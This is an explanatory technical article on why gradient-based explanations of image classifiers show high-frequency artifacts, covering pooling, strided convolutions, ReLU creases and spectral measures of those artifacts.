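# High-frequency artifacts in optimisation-based explanations of neural networks, and how spectral constraints remove them

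## What are optimisation-based explanations, and what do their artifacts look like?

An image classifier takes in a grid of pixel values and returns a score for each category it covers, such as "bee" or "white shark". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which compute these scores through many steps of simple arithmetic using millions of numbers called weights. Training on labelled photographs sets the weights. Reading them gives almost no idea why one photograph scores high for "bee" and another doesn't, so researchers use explanation methods to try to find out.

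Many of these methods use the input gradient, which gives, for each pixel and colour, the rate at which a score would rise if that value became slightly brighter. This can be computed because every step in the network is differentiable, or nearly so. The standard algorithm, backpropagation, needs a single backward pass through the network. Training uses the same algorithm to adjust the weights for a fixed set of photographs, whereas an optimisation-based explanation keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image, or at least reports which adjustments would change the score most.

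Following the gradient without constraints tends to produce fine-grained patterns that vary from one pixel to the next. These patterns, called high-frequency artifacts, raise the score enormously but look like static to a person. Much of the research on optimisation-based explanations has focused on suppressing them without also erasing what the network responds to in ordinary photographs.

### The four kinds of explanation

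Feature visualisation, or activation maximisation, builds an image from scratch that excites a chosen part of the network as strongly as possible. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, did this for whole classes, searching for the image $I$ that solves

$$\max_I \; S_c(I) - \lambda \lVert I \rVert_2^2$$

Here $S_c(I)$ is the network's score for class $c$, and the second term is a charge on large pixel values, with $\lambda$ setting the rate. They began with a blank image and climbed: compute the gradient, move every pixel a little way along it, repeat. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, write one such step, without the penalty, as

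$$x \leftarrow x + \eta \, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $f$ is the response of whatever one wants to excite. That can be a single neuron, a channel (one pattern detector applied at every position in the image), a whole layer or a class. Their own experiments run for a thousand steps.

The usual target for a class is its logit, the raw score, rather than its final probability. The classifier's last operation, the softmax, converts logits into probabilities that each depend on the scores of all classes: $P_c = e^{S_c} / \sum_j e^{S_j}$. An image can therefore raise the probability of "bee" just by lowering the other scores, without containing anything bee-like. Simonyan and colleagues tried both targets and got poor pictures from the probabilities. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) found the same in *Feature Visualization* but were less sure why; they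 thought the softmax might simply be harder to optimise through.

An attribution map starts from a real photograph and scores each pixel by its contribution to the output, usually as a heat map. The simplest version also comes from Simonyan and colleagues. Close to a given photograph $I_0$, the score behaves roughly like a linear function $w \cdot I + b$, where $w$ is the input gradient at $I_0$. The map takes the size of each entry of $w$:

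$$M_{ij} = \max_k \left| \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I_{ijk}} \right|_{I_0}$$

for the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$, with the maximum running over the colour channels $k$. Strictly speaking this method optimises nothing, since it stops after one backward pass. It belongs in the family because the gradient on display is, signs aside, the very step that feature visualisation would take if it started from that photograph. Grain in the gradient spoils both.

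Learned masks grew out of dissatisfaction with such maps. For a purely linear classifier, as Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, pointed out, the gradient is the same whatever the image, so it carries no information about the photograph at hand. They asked instead which region one would have to delete for the score to collapse:

$$\min_{m} \; \lambda \lVert 1 - m \rVert_1 + f_c(\Phi(x_0; m))$$

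Each pixel gets a mask value $m$ between 0 and 1. A value of 1 keeps the pixel, and a value of 0 replaces it with an average colour, random noise or a blurred copy of the photograph. $\Phi(x_0; m)$ is the altered photograph, and $f_c$ is its score for the class in question. The first term penalises deleted area, so the solution should be the smallest deletion sufficient to lower that score.

Counterfactual images are the most direct of the four. They answer the question "what minimal change to this image would flip the model's prediction?" (*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, 2026). The counterfactual is $x' = x + \delta$, where $x$ is the original image and $\delta$ is the change. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) requires $\delta$ to flip the label while being as small as possible, perceptible and meaningful.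 In an example from *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025), a hair-colour classifier switches from "blond" to "non-blond" when the hair in a portrait darkens, but also when the face gains a beard, which should not affect the prediction. Counterfactuals are useful because they can reveal this kind of reliance on irrelevant features.

### What unconstrained ascent produces

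Olah and colleagues tested feature visualisation without the penalty or any other restraint on GoogLeNet, a convolutional network (one that slides small filters across the image) trained on the ImageNet photograph collection. They started with an image of random noise, chose a neuron and followed the gradient to increase its response. The resulting image, which they call "a kind of neural network optical illusion", was full of noise and nonsensical fine patterns, yet the neuron responded strongly to it. Carefully tuning the step size did not remove the patterns. With enough steps, some of what the neuron detects in ordinary photographs does appear, but the fine patterns still dominate. The image is therefore a mixture, and the neuron's high response gives no way to separate the recognisable part from the rest. The origin of the patterns is only partly clear, though Olah and colleagues attribute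 them partly to operations inside the network that shrink the image.

The other kinds of explanation have different artifacts. Gradient heat maps look grainy, with bright specks scattered over parts of the photograph where the object isn't. Masks can have more elaborate artifacts. When Fong and Vedaldi optimised masks against GoogLeNet with the bare formula above, one mask drew structured swirls along the rim of a cup. Another put sharp-edged shapes in the sky and failed to delete the pole. These masks are good solutions under the formula, because they lower the score while deleting only a small area, but they fail to locate the evidence for the class.

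A failed counterfactual looks like nothing at all. The photograph seems unchanged and the prediction is different.

### Visible noise and invisible changes

Such a photograph is an adversarial example. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term, and they found their examples by solving the following problem for a photograph $x$ and a wrong label $l$:

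$$\min_r \lVert r \rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x + r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

The last condition only keeps the pixel values within the valid range. The problem is otherwise the same as the definition of a counterfactual, without the words "perceptible" and "meaningful". A search for only the smallest sufficient change will tend to return an adversarial example, and Szegedy and colleagues produced one for every sample they tried, on every network they studied. They got AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, to label a varied set of photographs "ostrich" with an average distortion of 0.0065, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. They had to magnify the changes tenfold to show them to readers. The definition has barely changed since then, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still describes a small, well-crafted change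 that can leave two pictures looking identical.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows that a step of 0.007 per pixel, about the smallest brightness difference that an ordinary 8-bit image file can store, can change GoogLeNet's answer. It explains how such a small change can have a large effect using only a weighted sum. Suppose a unit computes $w \cdot x$, and we shift each input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign. The output then grows by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight and $n$ is the number of inputs. A colour image 224 pixels on a side holds about 150,000 numbers, so if every weight has size 0.01, steps of 0.007 raise the output by about 10.5. Steps of the same size with random signs mostly cancel, and would typically move the output by about 0.03.

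Experiments also show this gap between aligned and random changes. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to small images of handwritten digits until a person could hardly read them, and the classifier still got 51% right. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero.

Writers on feature visualisation often equate adversarial examples with the static in synthesised images. Olah and colleagues write that without constraints "we end up with adversarial examples", and Zhu and Cangelosi describe the two similarly. They are related, because the same gradient produces both. But the changes to an adversarial photograph are too small to see, whereas a synthesised image has no original to stay close to and no limit on how far it can change, so the pattern builds up over hundreds of steps until it visibly covers the picture.

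The two also differ in how they are defined. An adversarial example is a small change to the input that has a large effect on the output, however fine or smooth the pattern is. A faint, smooth tint spread across a photograph would count as adversarial if it flipped the label. The argument from weighted sums does not involve fineness either, since it would still hold if all the pixels were shuffled, whereas fineness depends entirely on their order. This matters for the choice of remedy because smoothing an explanation reduces fine patterns but may not remove invisible ones.

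### Spatial frequency and the Fourier transform

Spatial frequency measures how quickly brightness varies across an image, so finer detail has a higher frequency. Its unit is cycles per pixel, where one cycle is a full change from dark to light and back. A cycle takes at least two pixels, so the highest frequency a digital image can represent is half a cycle per pixel, or 112 cycles across an image 224 pixels wide.

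The Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves of different frequencies. For a single row of $N$ pixels $x_0, \dots, x_{N-1}$, the coefficient for the wave that completes $k$ cycles along the row is

$$X_k = \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x_n \, e^{-2\pi i k n / N}$$

Each coefficient is a complex number. Its magnitude $|X_k|$ gives the strength of the wave, and its phase, an angle, gives the position of the crests. The inverse transform recovers the original pixels exactly from the coefficients.

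Two rows of pixels can have the same minimum, maximum and average brightness but very different transforms. For example, this is true of a smooth ramp with brightness 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and a row that alternates 0, 7, 0, 7, 0, 7, 0, 7.

| Frequency (cycles per pixel) | Ramp: magnitude | Ramp: share of variation | Alternating: magnitude | Alternating: share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
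| 0 (the average) | 28 | – | 28 | – |
| 1/8 | 10.5 | 65% | 0 | 0% |
| 1/4 | 5.7 | 19% | 0 | 0% |
| 3/8 | 4.3 | 11% | 0 | 0% |
| 1/2 | 4.0 | 5% | 28 | 100% |

The shares are calculated from power, the squared magnitude of each coefficient. Each of the three middle frequencies also has a mirror-image coefficient, and the shares count both. Nearly two thirds of the ramp's variation is in the slowest wave, and all of the alternating row's variation is in the fastest. The ramp has a small share at high frequencies because the transform treats the row as if it repeated, so brightness drops from 7 to 0 within one pixel where the end meets the start. Brightness changes similarly abruptly at the outline of an object against a bright sky, which is why removing the high frequencies from a photograph softens its edges.

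If the alternating row slides along by one pixel, so that it reads 7, 0, 7, 0 and so on, every magnitude stays the same and only the phase of the fastest wave changes, by half a turn. Experiments on human vision have found that phase carries most of what people recognise in pictures of real things. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) used this result as the starting point for MACO, a method that adjusts the phases and leaves the magnitudes fixed.

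In a full image the waves run in every direction, so the transform is a grid. Distance from the centre gives a wave's frequency, and the angle gives its direction. The power spectrum gives the power at each point, which in photographs falls as frequency rises. Neighbouring pixels mostly belong to the same surface and have nearly the same colour, so slow variation accounts for most of the energy. Zhu and Cangelosi contrast this with the input gradient, which often has large components at high frequencies. If an image accumulates such a gradient for a thousand steps, its spectrum should drift away from that of a photograph, and one can check this by measuring it.

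### How researchers measure the artifacts

Fel and colleagues made that check on a vision transformer, a newer type of network that cuts an image into patches and relates every patch to every other. They synthesised ten images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes by maximising the class's logit, then compared the average spectrum of all 10,000 images with that of the ImageNet training photographs. The synthesised images had much more energy at high frequencies.

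Fel and colleagues made these images with the 2017 technique of Olah and colleagues, which works in Fourier space and deliberately boosts low frequencies, so the high-frequency excess remained even after an attempt to reduce it. The comparison does not show how large the excess would have been with unconstrained gradient ascent on the same network. Fel and colleagues did not find the excess in older networks such as LeNet and VGG.

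The comparison also has smaller limitations as a measuring tool. It gives two pictures to view side by side but no summary number. Fel and colleagues label the quantity as power, but their formula averages magnitudes, and a threefold excess in magnitude is a ninefold excess in power. More seriously, a magnitude spectrum ignores phase, so a photograph with its phases scrambled until no object remained would still pass this test perfectly.

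For heat maps, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2024), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, boiled the spectrum down to one number. They computed maps for 1,000 images and averaged the magnitudes of their transforms. They then averaged again around each circle of equal frequency, which leaves a single curve of magnitude against frequency. The slope of the best straight line through that curve is the power/frequency slope. A steeply negative slope means little high-frequency content, and a slope near zero means a lot. On this evidence, maps built from the input gradient contain more high-frequency power than maps from methods that only alter the photograph and record how the output changes. (At one point the paper gives the gradient-based maps the "lower" slope, which squares with its own definition only if "lower" means closer to zero.)

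A straight line is a crude summary, though. Some of the curves that Muzellec and colleagues plot for gradients turn upwards at the highest frequencies, where a pixel-by-pixel checkerboard would appear, and a line fitted to the whole curve hides most of that rise. Averaging around circles discards direction, so vertical stripes and a diagonal weave of the same frequency look the same on the curve. Slopes from images of different sizes are also not comparable, because the curves have different lengths.

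Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, chose a different summary, the spectrum's centre of gravity. They call it expected frequency:

$$\mathrm{EF} = \int \omega \, S(\omega) \, d\omega$$

where $S(\omega)$ is the share of the explanation's power at frequency $\omega$, after averaging over directions and scaling so that the shares add up to one. For the eight-pixel rows above, leaving out the average brightness, the ramp has an expected frequency of about 0.19 cycles per pixel and the alternating row has 0.5. The published values don't read so naturally. They are averages over 1,000 images, scaled by 10,000, and the raw gradient of ResNet-50 (a widely used convolutional network) comes out at 0.263 against 0.222 for a vision transformer. It is the comparison that carries the meaning, not the unit.

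Before taking the transform, Mehrpanah and colleagues replace each pixel's value in the heat map with its rank among all the pixels. This keeps a few extreme values from dominating the result, and it fits their view that the order of importance matters more than the amounts. But it also means that faint grain in an empty sky counts as much as strong grain on the object. Two maps that rank the pixels in the same order get the same score, however different they look.

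Expected frequency is also an average, so very different spectra can have the same value. Several of the spectra in the paper have spikes at middle frequencies, and some jump at the highest frequencies. Mehrpanah and colleagues suspect that the jump reflects the network's reliance on the edges of objects. If they are right, part of the increase in expected frequency comes from object edges, which a person would recognise at once, and not from artifacts.

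The spectrum of a finished counterfactual image is nearly useless for detecting distortion, because the original photograph dominates it. If the photograph's pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25, a distortion of 0.0065 adds less than a thousandth to its power, which is hard to see among the high frequencies from the photograph's own edges. Subtracting the original and taking the spectrum of the difference avoids this problem. That spectrum measures how fine the change is, but not what the change means. Darkening hair is mostly a smooth change, for example, while adding a beard introduces many high frequencies.

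## Why does the gradient contain so much high-frequency signal?

The high frequencies come from several sources, which do not all need the same remedy. Downsampling layers, which shrink the image, leave a regular grid in the gradient. Differentiation amplifies small, rapid variations in the model's score, and the sharp bends in the most common type of network produce many of them. An image also has so many pixels that a pattern too faint to see can still change the score a lot. Of these sources, downsampling has the best experimental support and is simple enough to work through by hand.

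### Downsampling

A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a kernel, across its input and computes a weighted sum at each position. The distance between positions is the stride. With a stride of 1 the output is about as large as the input, and with a stride of 2 it is half as wide and high. In the backward pass the gradient travels from the smaller output to the larger input, and the kernel determines how much of it each input pixel receives.

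Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) give a minimal example. Take an image of 16 by 16 pixels that all have the value 1, apply the kernel

$$k=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

with a stride of 2, and add up the 64 outputs. The kernel covers one 2 by 2 block, jumps to the next and never overlaps its earlier positions, so each pixel meets exactly one of the four weights. The gradient of the sum at that pixel is simply the weight it met. Three pixels in every block get 1 and the fourth gets −1. A perfectly flat image therefore has a patterned gradient, and a photograph would have the same one, since this layer is linear and its gradient does not depend on the input.

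To see which frequencies the pattern contains, split one block into four simpler ones:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}=\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}+\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}+\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\-1&-1\end{pmatrix}-\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Repeated across the image, these four patterns are a flat field, vertical stripes, horizontal stripes and a checkerboard. Each has a strength of ½ and so contributes ¼ to the average squared gradient, which is 1. All except the flat field are at the highest frequency, half a cycle per pixel, in one or both directions, so three quarters of the energy is at that frequency. With a stride of 1, each of the four weights would apply once to every pixel away from the border. Those pixels would all have a gradient of 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2, and the pattern would vanish.

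Pooling layers also shrink the image, but without learned weights. Max-pooling over 2 by 2 blocks outputs the largest of the four values in each block. A tiny change to any of the other three doesn't affect the output, so if every output has a gradient of 1, the largest pixel in each block gets a gradient of 1 and the others get 0. Average-pooling outputs the mean, so each pixel gets 0.25.

| Operation | Gradient in each 2 by 2 block (top row; bottom row) | Energy in the flat field | Energy at the highest frequency |
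|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution, stride 2 | 1, 1; 1, −1 | 25% | 75% |
| Same kernel, stride 1 | 2, 2; 2, 2 | 100% | 0% |
| Max-pooling, top-left pixel always largest | 1, 0; 0, 0 | 25% | 75% |
| Average-pooling | ¼, ¼; ¼, ¼ | 100% | 0% |

In a photograph, the corner that holds the largest pixel varies from block to block. If the variation is random, the flat field still has only a quarter of the energy, but the rest is spread over the spectrum instead of concentrated at a single frequency. This spread-out energy rises from zero at the lowest frequencies towards the highest, and the result looks like disorderly grain. This fits *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016), which reports both regular checkerboards and a less organised fine pattern in images made by gradient ascent, and attributes the less organised pattern to max-pooling.

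Average-pooling also leaves some high-frequency signal in the gradient, because small steps appear at the borders between blocks with different gradients. But neighbouring pixels within a block always have the same gradient, so the gradient cannot contain stripes or checkerboards that alternate from pixel to pixel.

Odena and colleagues mainly studied the checkerboards that appear when a network generates images. Generators often enlarge a small grid with an operation called deconvolution, in which each point of the small grid contributes to a square of the larger one. If the size of the square is not a multiple of the spacing between squares, some pixels receive more contributions than others. With a size of 3 and a spacing of 2, some pixels receive twice as many as others along a row and four times as many in the plane. This also affects explanations, because the backward pass of a convolution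 is exactly a deconvolution. An ordinary 3 by 3 convolution with stride 2 therefore gives some input pixels four times as many gradient contributions as others, whatever the weights are. Matching the size to the stride evens out the number of contributions but not their values, as the 2 by 2 example shows.

Networks downsample several times. A ResNet-50 shrinks an image from 224 pixels on a side to 7 in five halvings, so the gradient can contain grids with periods of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 pixels. With five rounds of max-pooling and nothing in between, the gradient from each final output would reach only one of the 1,024 pixels that output covers. The stride-1 convolutions between the downsampling steps prevent this by spreading each gradient value over its neighbours, which dampens the grid.

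The most extreme case is a 1 by 1 convolution with stride 2, which ignores three pixels out of four. Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2023) point out in *How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* that ResNets contain such layers. In most ResNets a parallel branch with a larger kernel still reaches the ignored pixels, so the imbalance is large but not total. This mattered to the researchers because they were reconstructing photographs from the internal activations of a ResNet-50, and unconstrained gradient descent gave noisy reconstructions. They scored each reconstruction by feeding it to a second network and comparing the resulting activations with those for the original photograph, using cosine similarity, where 1 is a perfect match.

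For an early layer and photographs of wild animals, unconstrained gradient descent scored 0.974 when the second network was a ResNet-34, which also shrinks images with strided convolutions. A competing method, built on a generator trained on animal faces, scored 0.954. With VGG19, which uses max-pooling instead, gradient descent scored 0.722 and the competing method 0.801. Part of what gradient descent had put into the image apparently affected only networks with a similar sampling grid. The two ResNets have more in common than their strides, so downsampling may not explain the whole difference.

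Two experiments come closer to isolating the effect of the stride. Odena and colleagues used generative adversarial networks, in which a generator learns to make realistic images by following the gradient of a second network, the discriminator. They chose a generator whose design made checkerboard patterns neither more nor less likely. When the first layer of the discriminator had a stride of 2, the generated images had strong artifacts with a period of two pixels. With a regular convolution in that layer, the artifacts were very mild, so the strong pattern came from the discriminator's gradient.

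The other experiment is by Arya, Agnihotri and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks*. A B-cos network is an image classifier whose output for a given image can be written as a weighted sum of the pixels. The heat map shows each pixel's share of that sum. It differs slightly from the input gradient but is computed through the same layers. On chest X-rays, these maps had conspicuous grid patterns. Arya and colleagues replaced every stride-2 convolution with a stride-1 convolution followed by a low-pass filter and downsampling, and the grids disappeared. On one pneumonia dataset, the overlap between the maps of a ResNet-50 version and the boxes marking the disease rose from 4.7% to about 10%.

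Aliasing in the forward pass, which Arya and colleagues give as the cause of the grid, can't fully explain it. When a layer keeps every second value of a signal, fast variation in the signal can reappear as false slow variation. But the flat image of ones has no fast variation to alias, and its gradient still has a checkerboard. In the backward pass, the layer puts values at every second pixel and zeros in between, which creates high-frequency copies of the slow gradient. A low-pass filter in the layer suppresses both effects, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

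The grid may also affect what the network learns. Training uses the same backward pass, and *Fixed smooth convolutional layer for avoiding checkerboard artifacts in CNNs* (2020) argues that checkerboards in the gradients therefore disturb the kernels of any classifier with strided layers. If so, some of the pattern will be in the weights, and filtering the gradient afterwards would not remove it from them.

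### The pooling experiments

Muzellec and colleagues looked for these patterns in full-sized classifiers. They backpropagated a ResNet-50's class score to the input and measured the gradient's power/frequency slope at every layer (a slope closer to zero means more high-frequency content). They saw no strong high-frequency pattern near the output. A checkerboard appeared after the gradient passed the first downsampling step, and the high frequencies grew from there towards the input. The slope jumped at each max-pooling step between blocks of layers and stayed fairly stable within each block.

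They then repeated the measurement on an untrained ResNet-50, and the curve had a similar shape, so these frequencies can appear without any training. Herdt and colleagues had found the same in 2023 using images instead of spectra. Reconstructions from an untrained ResNet-34 were noisy, and replacing its strided layers with bilinear downsampling, which blends neighbouring pixels, reduced the noise.

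In a third version of the ResNet-50, Muzellec and colleagues replaced max-pooling with average-pooling, and the high-frequency content dropped throughout. They conclude that max-pooling is a primary source of it, though the jumps are weaker evidence for this than they seem.

Gradient maps differ in size from block to block, and slopes from maps of different sizes are not comparable. The jumps occur exactly where the size changes. Comparing networks at the same layer avoids this problem, but the average-pooling version lacked strided convolutions as well as max-pooling, so the drop measures the combined effect of removing both.

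Their tests on VGG16, a simpler network without ResNet's parallel branches, are more informative about max-pooling. Right after a max-pooling layer, the gradient's spectrum rose towards the highest frequencies, while the spectra after ordinary convolutions had less power there. When average-pooling replaced max-pooling, the gradient had less high-frequency power after the pooling layers than after the convolutions. Within each block, the other layers seemed to smooth the gradient, as expected from stride-1 convolutions, until the next max-pooling layer added high-frequency power again. The untrained VGG16 had slightly more high-frequency content than the trained one.

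Muzellec and colleagues also varied the stride of the max-pooling in VGG16. A stride of 1, which makes the blocks overlap and leaves the image at full size, reduced the high frequencies that each layer added. Selecting a maximum and skipping positions therefore both seem to matter, but increasing the stride from 2 to 4 made no clear difference.

Some high-frequency power remained after every substitution. Even with average-pooling, the ResNet-50 curves rose at the highest frequencies, which Muzellec and colleagues tentatively attributed to striding. *Feature Visualization* also treats downsampling as only part of the explanation. The other possible explanations concern the function the network computes, regardless of how its layers are arranged.

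### Differentiation as a high-pass filter

Suppose we take one pixel of a photograph, turn its brightness gradually from black to white, leave all the other pixels alone and plot the class score. The curve might rise smoothly, or it might have small ripples. Like any curve, it is a sum of waves, and Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, asked what happens to those waves when an explanation method takes the derivative. For the whole image $x$, with $\hat f(\omega)$ as the strength of the wave with frequency $\omega$, the model function is

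$$f(x)=\int \hat f(\omega)\,e^{2\pi i\,\omega\cdot x}\,d\omega$$

The only part that depends on $x$ is the exponential, and differentiating it brings down a factor of $2\pi i\omega$:

$$\nabla f(x)=\int 2\pi i\,\omega\,\hat f(\omega)\,e^{2\pi i\,\omega\cdot x}\,d\omega$$

Taking the gradient scales the amplitude of each wave in the function in proportion to its frequency. Many heat maps use the squared gradient, where the factor becomes $4\pi^2\lVert\omega\rVert^2$, so a wave with ten times the frequency gets a factor a hundred times as large.

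A small example gives a sense of the scale. Let the score vary with one pixel's brightness $v$, between 0 and 1, as

$$s(v)=\sin(2\pi v)+0.05\,\sin(2\pi\cdot 100\,v)$$

The ripple is a twentieth as high as the main wave and hardly noticeable on a plot of the score, but its slope is up to five times as steep. The sign of the derivative at a given brightness therefore depends mostly on where that brightness falls on the ripple.

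Mehrpanah and colleagues call the gradient a high-pass filter for this reason. They prove little more than that multiplying by $\omega$ makes slow waves small. (The published proof sets the threshold frequency slightly wrong, but the result follows immediately if the threshold equals the bound.) A more serious limitation is that their framework assumes the network responds linearly to a distribution of slightly altered images. They admit this is a strong assumption and defend it only for small neighbourhoods of the image. The framework also covers SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image and so weakens the fast waves again.

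Mehrpanah and colleagues state explicitly that frequency here describes how the score changes with each pixel's value, not spatial patterns across the image. A score can oscillate rapidly without its gradient having high spatial frequency, and vice versa. A weighted sum of the pixels is linear in each pixel's value, so it doesn't oscillate, but if its weights alternate between 1 and −1 across the image, its gradient is a checkerboard. The score $\sin(1000\,\bar x)$, where $\bar x$ is the average brightness of the image, oscillates rapidly as the image brightens, but its gradient is the same at every pixel, so the heat map is a uniform grey.

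So differentiation can explain why a gradient is large and erratic, and why it changes abruptly between two photographs that look identical. But it does not by itself explain why a single heat map is grainy, because a model whose output changes erratically with pixel brightness need not have a gradient that changes erratically from one pixel to the next.

### Sharp bends in ReLU networks

Most convolutional classifiers use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, between their layers. It returns 0 for a negative input and leaves a positive input unchanged. A network of these units computes a function made of flat pieces joined at sharp creases, like a folded sheet of paper. The gradient is constant within each piece and jumps at the creases. As a result, according to *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a change too small for a person to notice can leave an image's label the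 same but alter its gradient drastically and with no obvious pattern.

Corners contain more high-frequency signal than smooth curves because the amplitudes of their frequency components fall more slowly as the frequency $\omega$ rises, in proportion to $1/\omega^2$. Differentiating a corner produces a jump and multiplies each amplitude by $\omega$, so the amplitudes then fall only as $1/\omega$.

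Mehrpanah and colleagues try to connect these creases to visible grain in the paper that introduced expected frequency. Their theorem concerns the tail of a power spectrum, which is the way power falls off at the highest frequencies. Stated informally, the theorem is that for data such as images, where neighbouring values are highly correlated, the tail of the trained network's own spectrum (along pixel values) is directly proportional to the tail of its gradient's spectrum (across the image). A network with sharper creases should then have grainier heat maps.

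The proof replaces the network with a simpler object. According to the theory of the neural tangent kernel, a very wide network behaves during training much like a weighted sum of comparisons with the training examples:

$$f(x)=\sum_i \alpha_i\,k(x,x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ are the training images, $\alpha_i$ are learned coefficients, and the kernel $k$ measures how similar two inputs are (it is unrelated to the kernel of a convolution). For ReLU networks, earlier work found that $k$ closely resembles the Laplace kernel, $e^{-|d|}$, where $d$ is the difference between the two inputs. The Laplace kernel has a sharp peak at $d=0$, whereas the Gaussian kernel, $e^{-d^2}$, has a rounded one.

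The rest of the argument needs only one training image and one image to explain. Follow the same row of pixels in both and draw two curves of brightness against position. Somewhere the curves will probably cross. At that position the difference is 0 and the kernel is at its peak. Because images vary smoothly, the difference near the crossing is roughly a straight line in the position $\tau$:

$$d(\tau)\approx a\,(\tau-\tau^*)$$

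where $\tau^*$ is the crossing and $a$ is the rate at which the curves separate. Walking along the row is then the same as sweeping through brightness differences at a constant speed. The derivative of the Laplace kernel jumps from 1 to −1 as $d$ passes through 0, so the gradient has a sudden jump at that pixel, and its spatial power falls off only as $1/\omega^2$. With the Gaussian kernel the derivative passes smoothly through 0 and the power falls off far faster. Additional crossings or training images make the tail larger but don't change how quickly it decays.

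It's an appealing picture, but the proof has a gap where it passes from images to pixels. The paper defines its kernels by the distance between two whole inputs, then applies them to one pixel at a time. With the ordinary Euclidean distance, one crossing is not enough to bring the distance between two photographs to 0. The gradient of the Laplace kernel is then

$$\nabla_x\, e^{-\lVert x-x_t\rVert}=-\,e^{-\lVert x-x_t\rVert}\,\frac{x-x_t}{\lVert x-x_t\rVert}$$

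which is just the difference between the explained image $x$ and the training image $x_t$, rescaled. It is as smooth as the photographs are and has no jump where the brightness curves cross. The jump does appear if the kernel adds up the absolute differences pixel by pixel, but the proof doesn't establish that real networks behave like that.

Mehrpanah and colleagues acknowledge other limitations. Kernel theory describes infinitely wide networks and can mislead about real ones. The analysis treats the image as continuous, and its smoothness assumption excludes object edges. They also used the general form of the theory rather than the version for convolutional networks, so it does not account for strides and pooling. The theorem therefore describes a possible second source of grain, separate from the grids.

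The experiments support the link better than the proof does. In small convolutional networks trained on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, rounding off the corner of the ReLU and changing nothing else in the architecture cut the expected frequency of the raw gradient from 0.390 to 0.202. Depth made little difference to how quickly the spectrum fell off. Skip connections, which let a signal bypass some layers, made the tail slightly heavier. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations using the statistics of a group of images, generally made it much heavier. The theorem doesn't cover batch normalisation, so the sharp bends can't be the only property that matters.

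### How faint patterns accumulate

Following the gradient strongly affects the network even though the changes are faint, and the gradient's graininess doesn't explain why. Goodfellow and colleagues explain this effect with their weighted-sum argument, which applies even to the smallest change that an image file can store.

An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 input values. An 8-bit file stores each as one of 256 levels, so on a scale from 0 to 1 the smallest possible step is 1/255. Consider a linear score whose weights are all 1 or −1, and move every input by a single step in the direction of its weight. Each input adds only 1/255 to the score, but together they add

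$$150{,}528\times\frac{1}{255}\approx 590$$

Nobody could see a change of one level in 256. Steps in random directions would typically move the score by only about 1.5.

The arrangement of the signs does not change this arithmetic, but it does determine how ordinary images affect the score. If the weights form a checkerboard, a flat grey image scores exactly 0. So does a smooth ramp from black on the left to white on the right, because each pair of neighbouring rows cancels. Real photographs would not cancel perfectly, because they have edges and textures, but a nearly invisible checkerboard could still easily outweigh everything else in the picture. A real network is not linear over the whole range of images, so the figure of 590 is an illustration of the mechanism and not a prediction of any particular logit.

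In feature visualisation, the high-frequency signal also accumulates over the steps of gradient ascent. The grid from downsampling stays in the same place relative to the pixels, so each step can reinforce the previous one. After 1,000 steps, a contribution that is identical every time has grown 1,000-fold, while one that changes at random has typically grown only about 32-fold. In DeepDream, a 2015 Google program that exaggerates whatever patterns a network detects in an image, Odena and colleagues saw severe artifacts when the network was applied at a fixed position. Applying it at a different position on each step reduced them, because the grids no longer lined up.

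Odena and colleagues also wondered whether uneven gradients make networks more vulnerable to adversarial examples, but did not test it. For a single pooling block, the answer depends on how the change to the input is limited. If each pixel may change by at most $\varepsilon$, the outputs of max-pooling and average-pooling can both rise by $\varepsilon$. If the limit applies to the Euclidean length of the whole change, as in the formula of Szegedy and colleagues, max-pooling is twice as sensitive. A change of length $r$ applied only to the largest pixel raises the max-pooling output by $r$, whereas the average-pooling output rises by at most $r/2$, when the change is spread evenly over the four pixels. Whether max-pooling is also more sensitive in a full network, with convolutions between the pooling layers, would have to be tested.

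### Vision transformers

Vision transformers have no max-pooling, but a standard one does use striding. It begins by cutting the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and turning each into a list of numbers, and *LeViT* (2021) points out that this step is a 16 by 16 convolution with a stride of 16. Muzellec and colleagues suggest that low-pass filtering improved the heat maps of vision transformers less than those of convolutional networks because transformers lack both pooling and striding, but they are right only about the lack of pooling.

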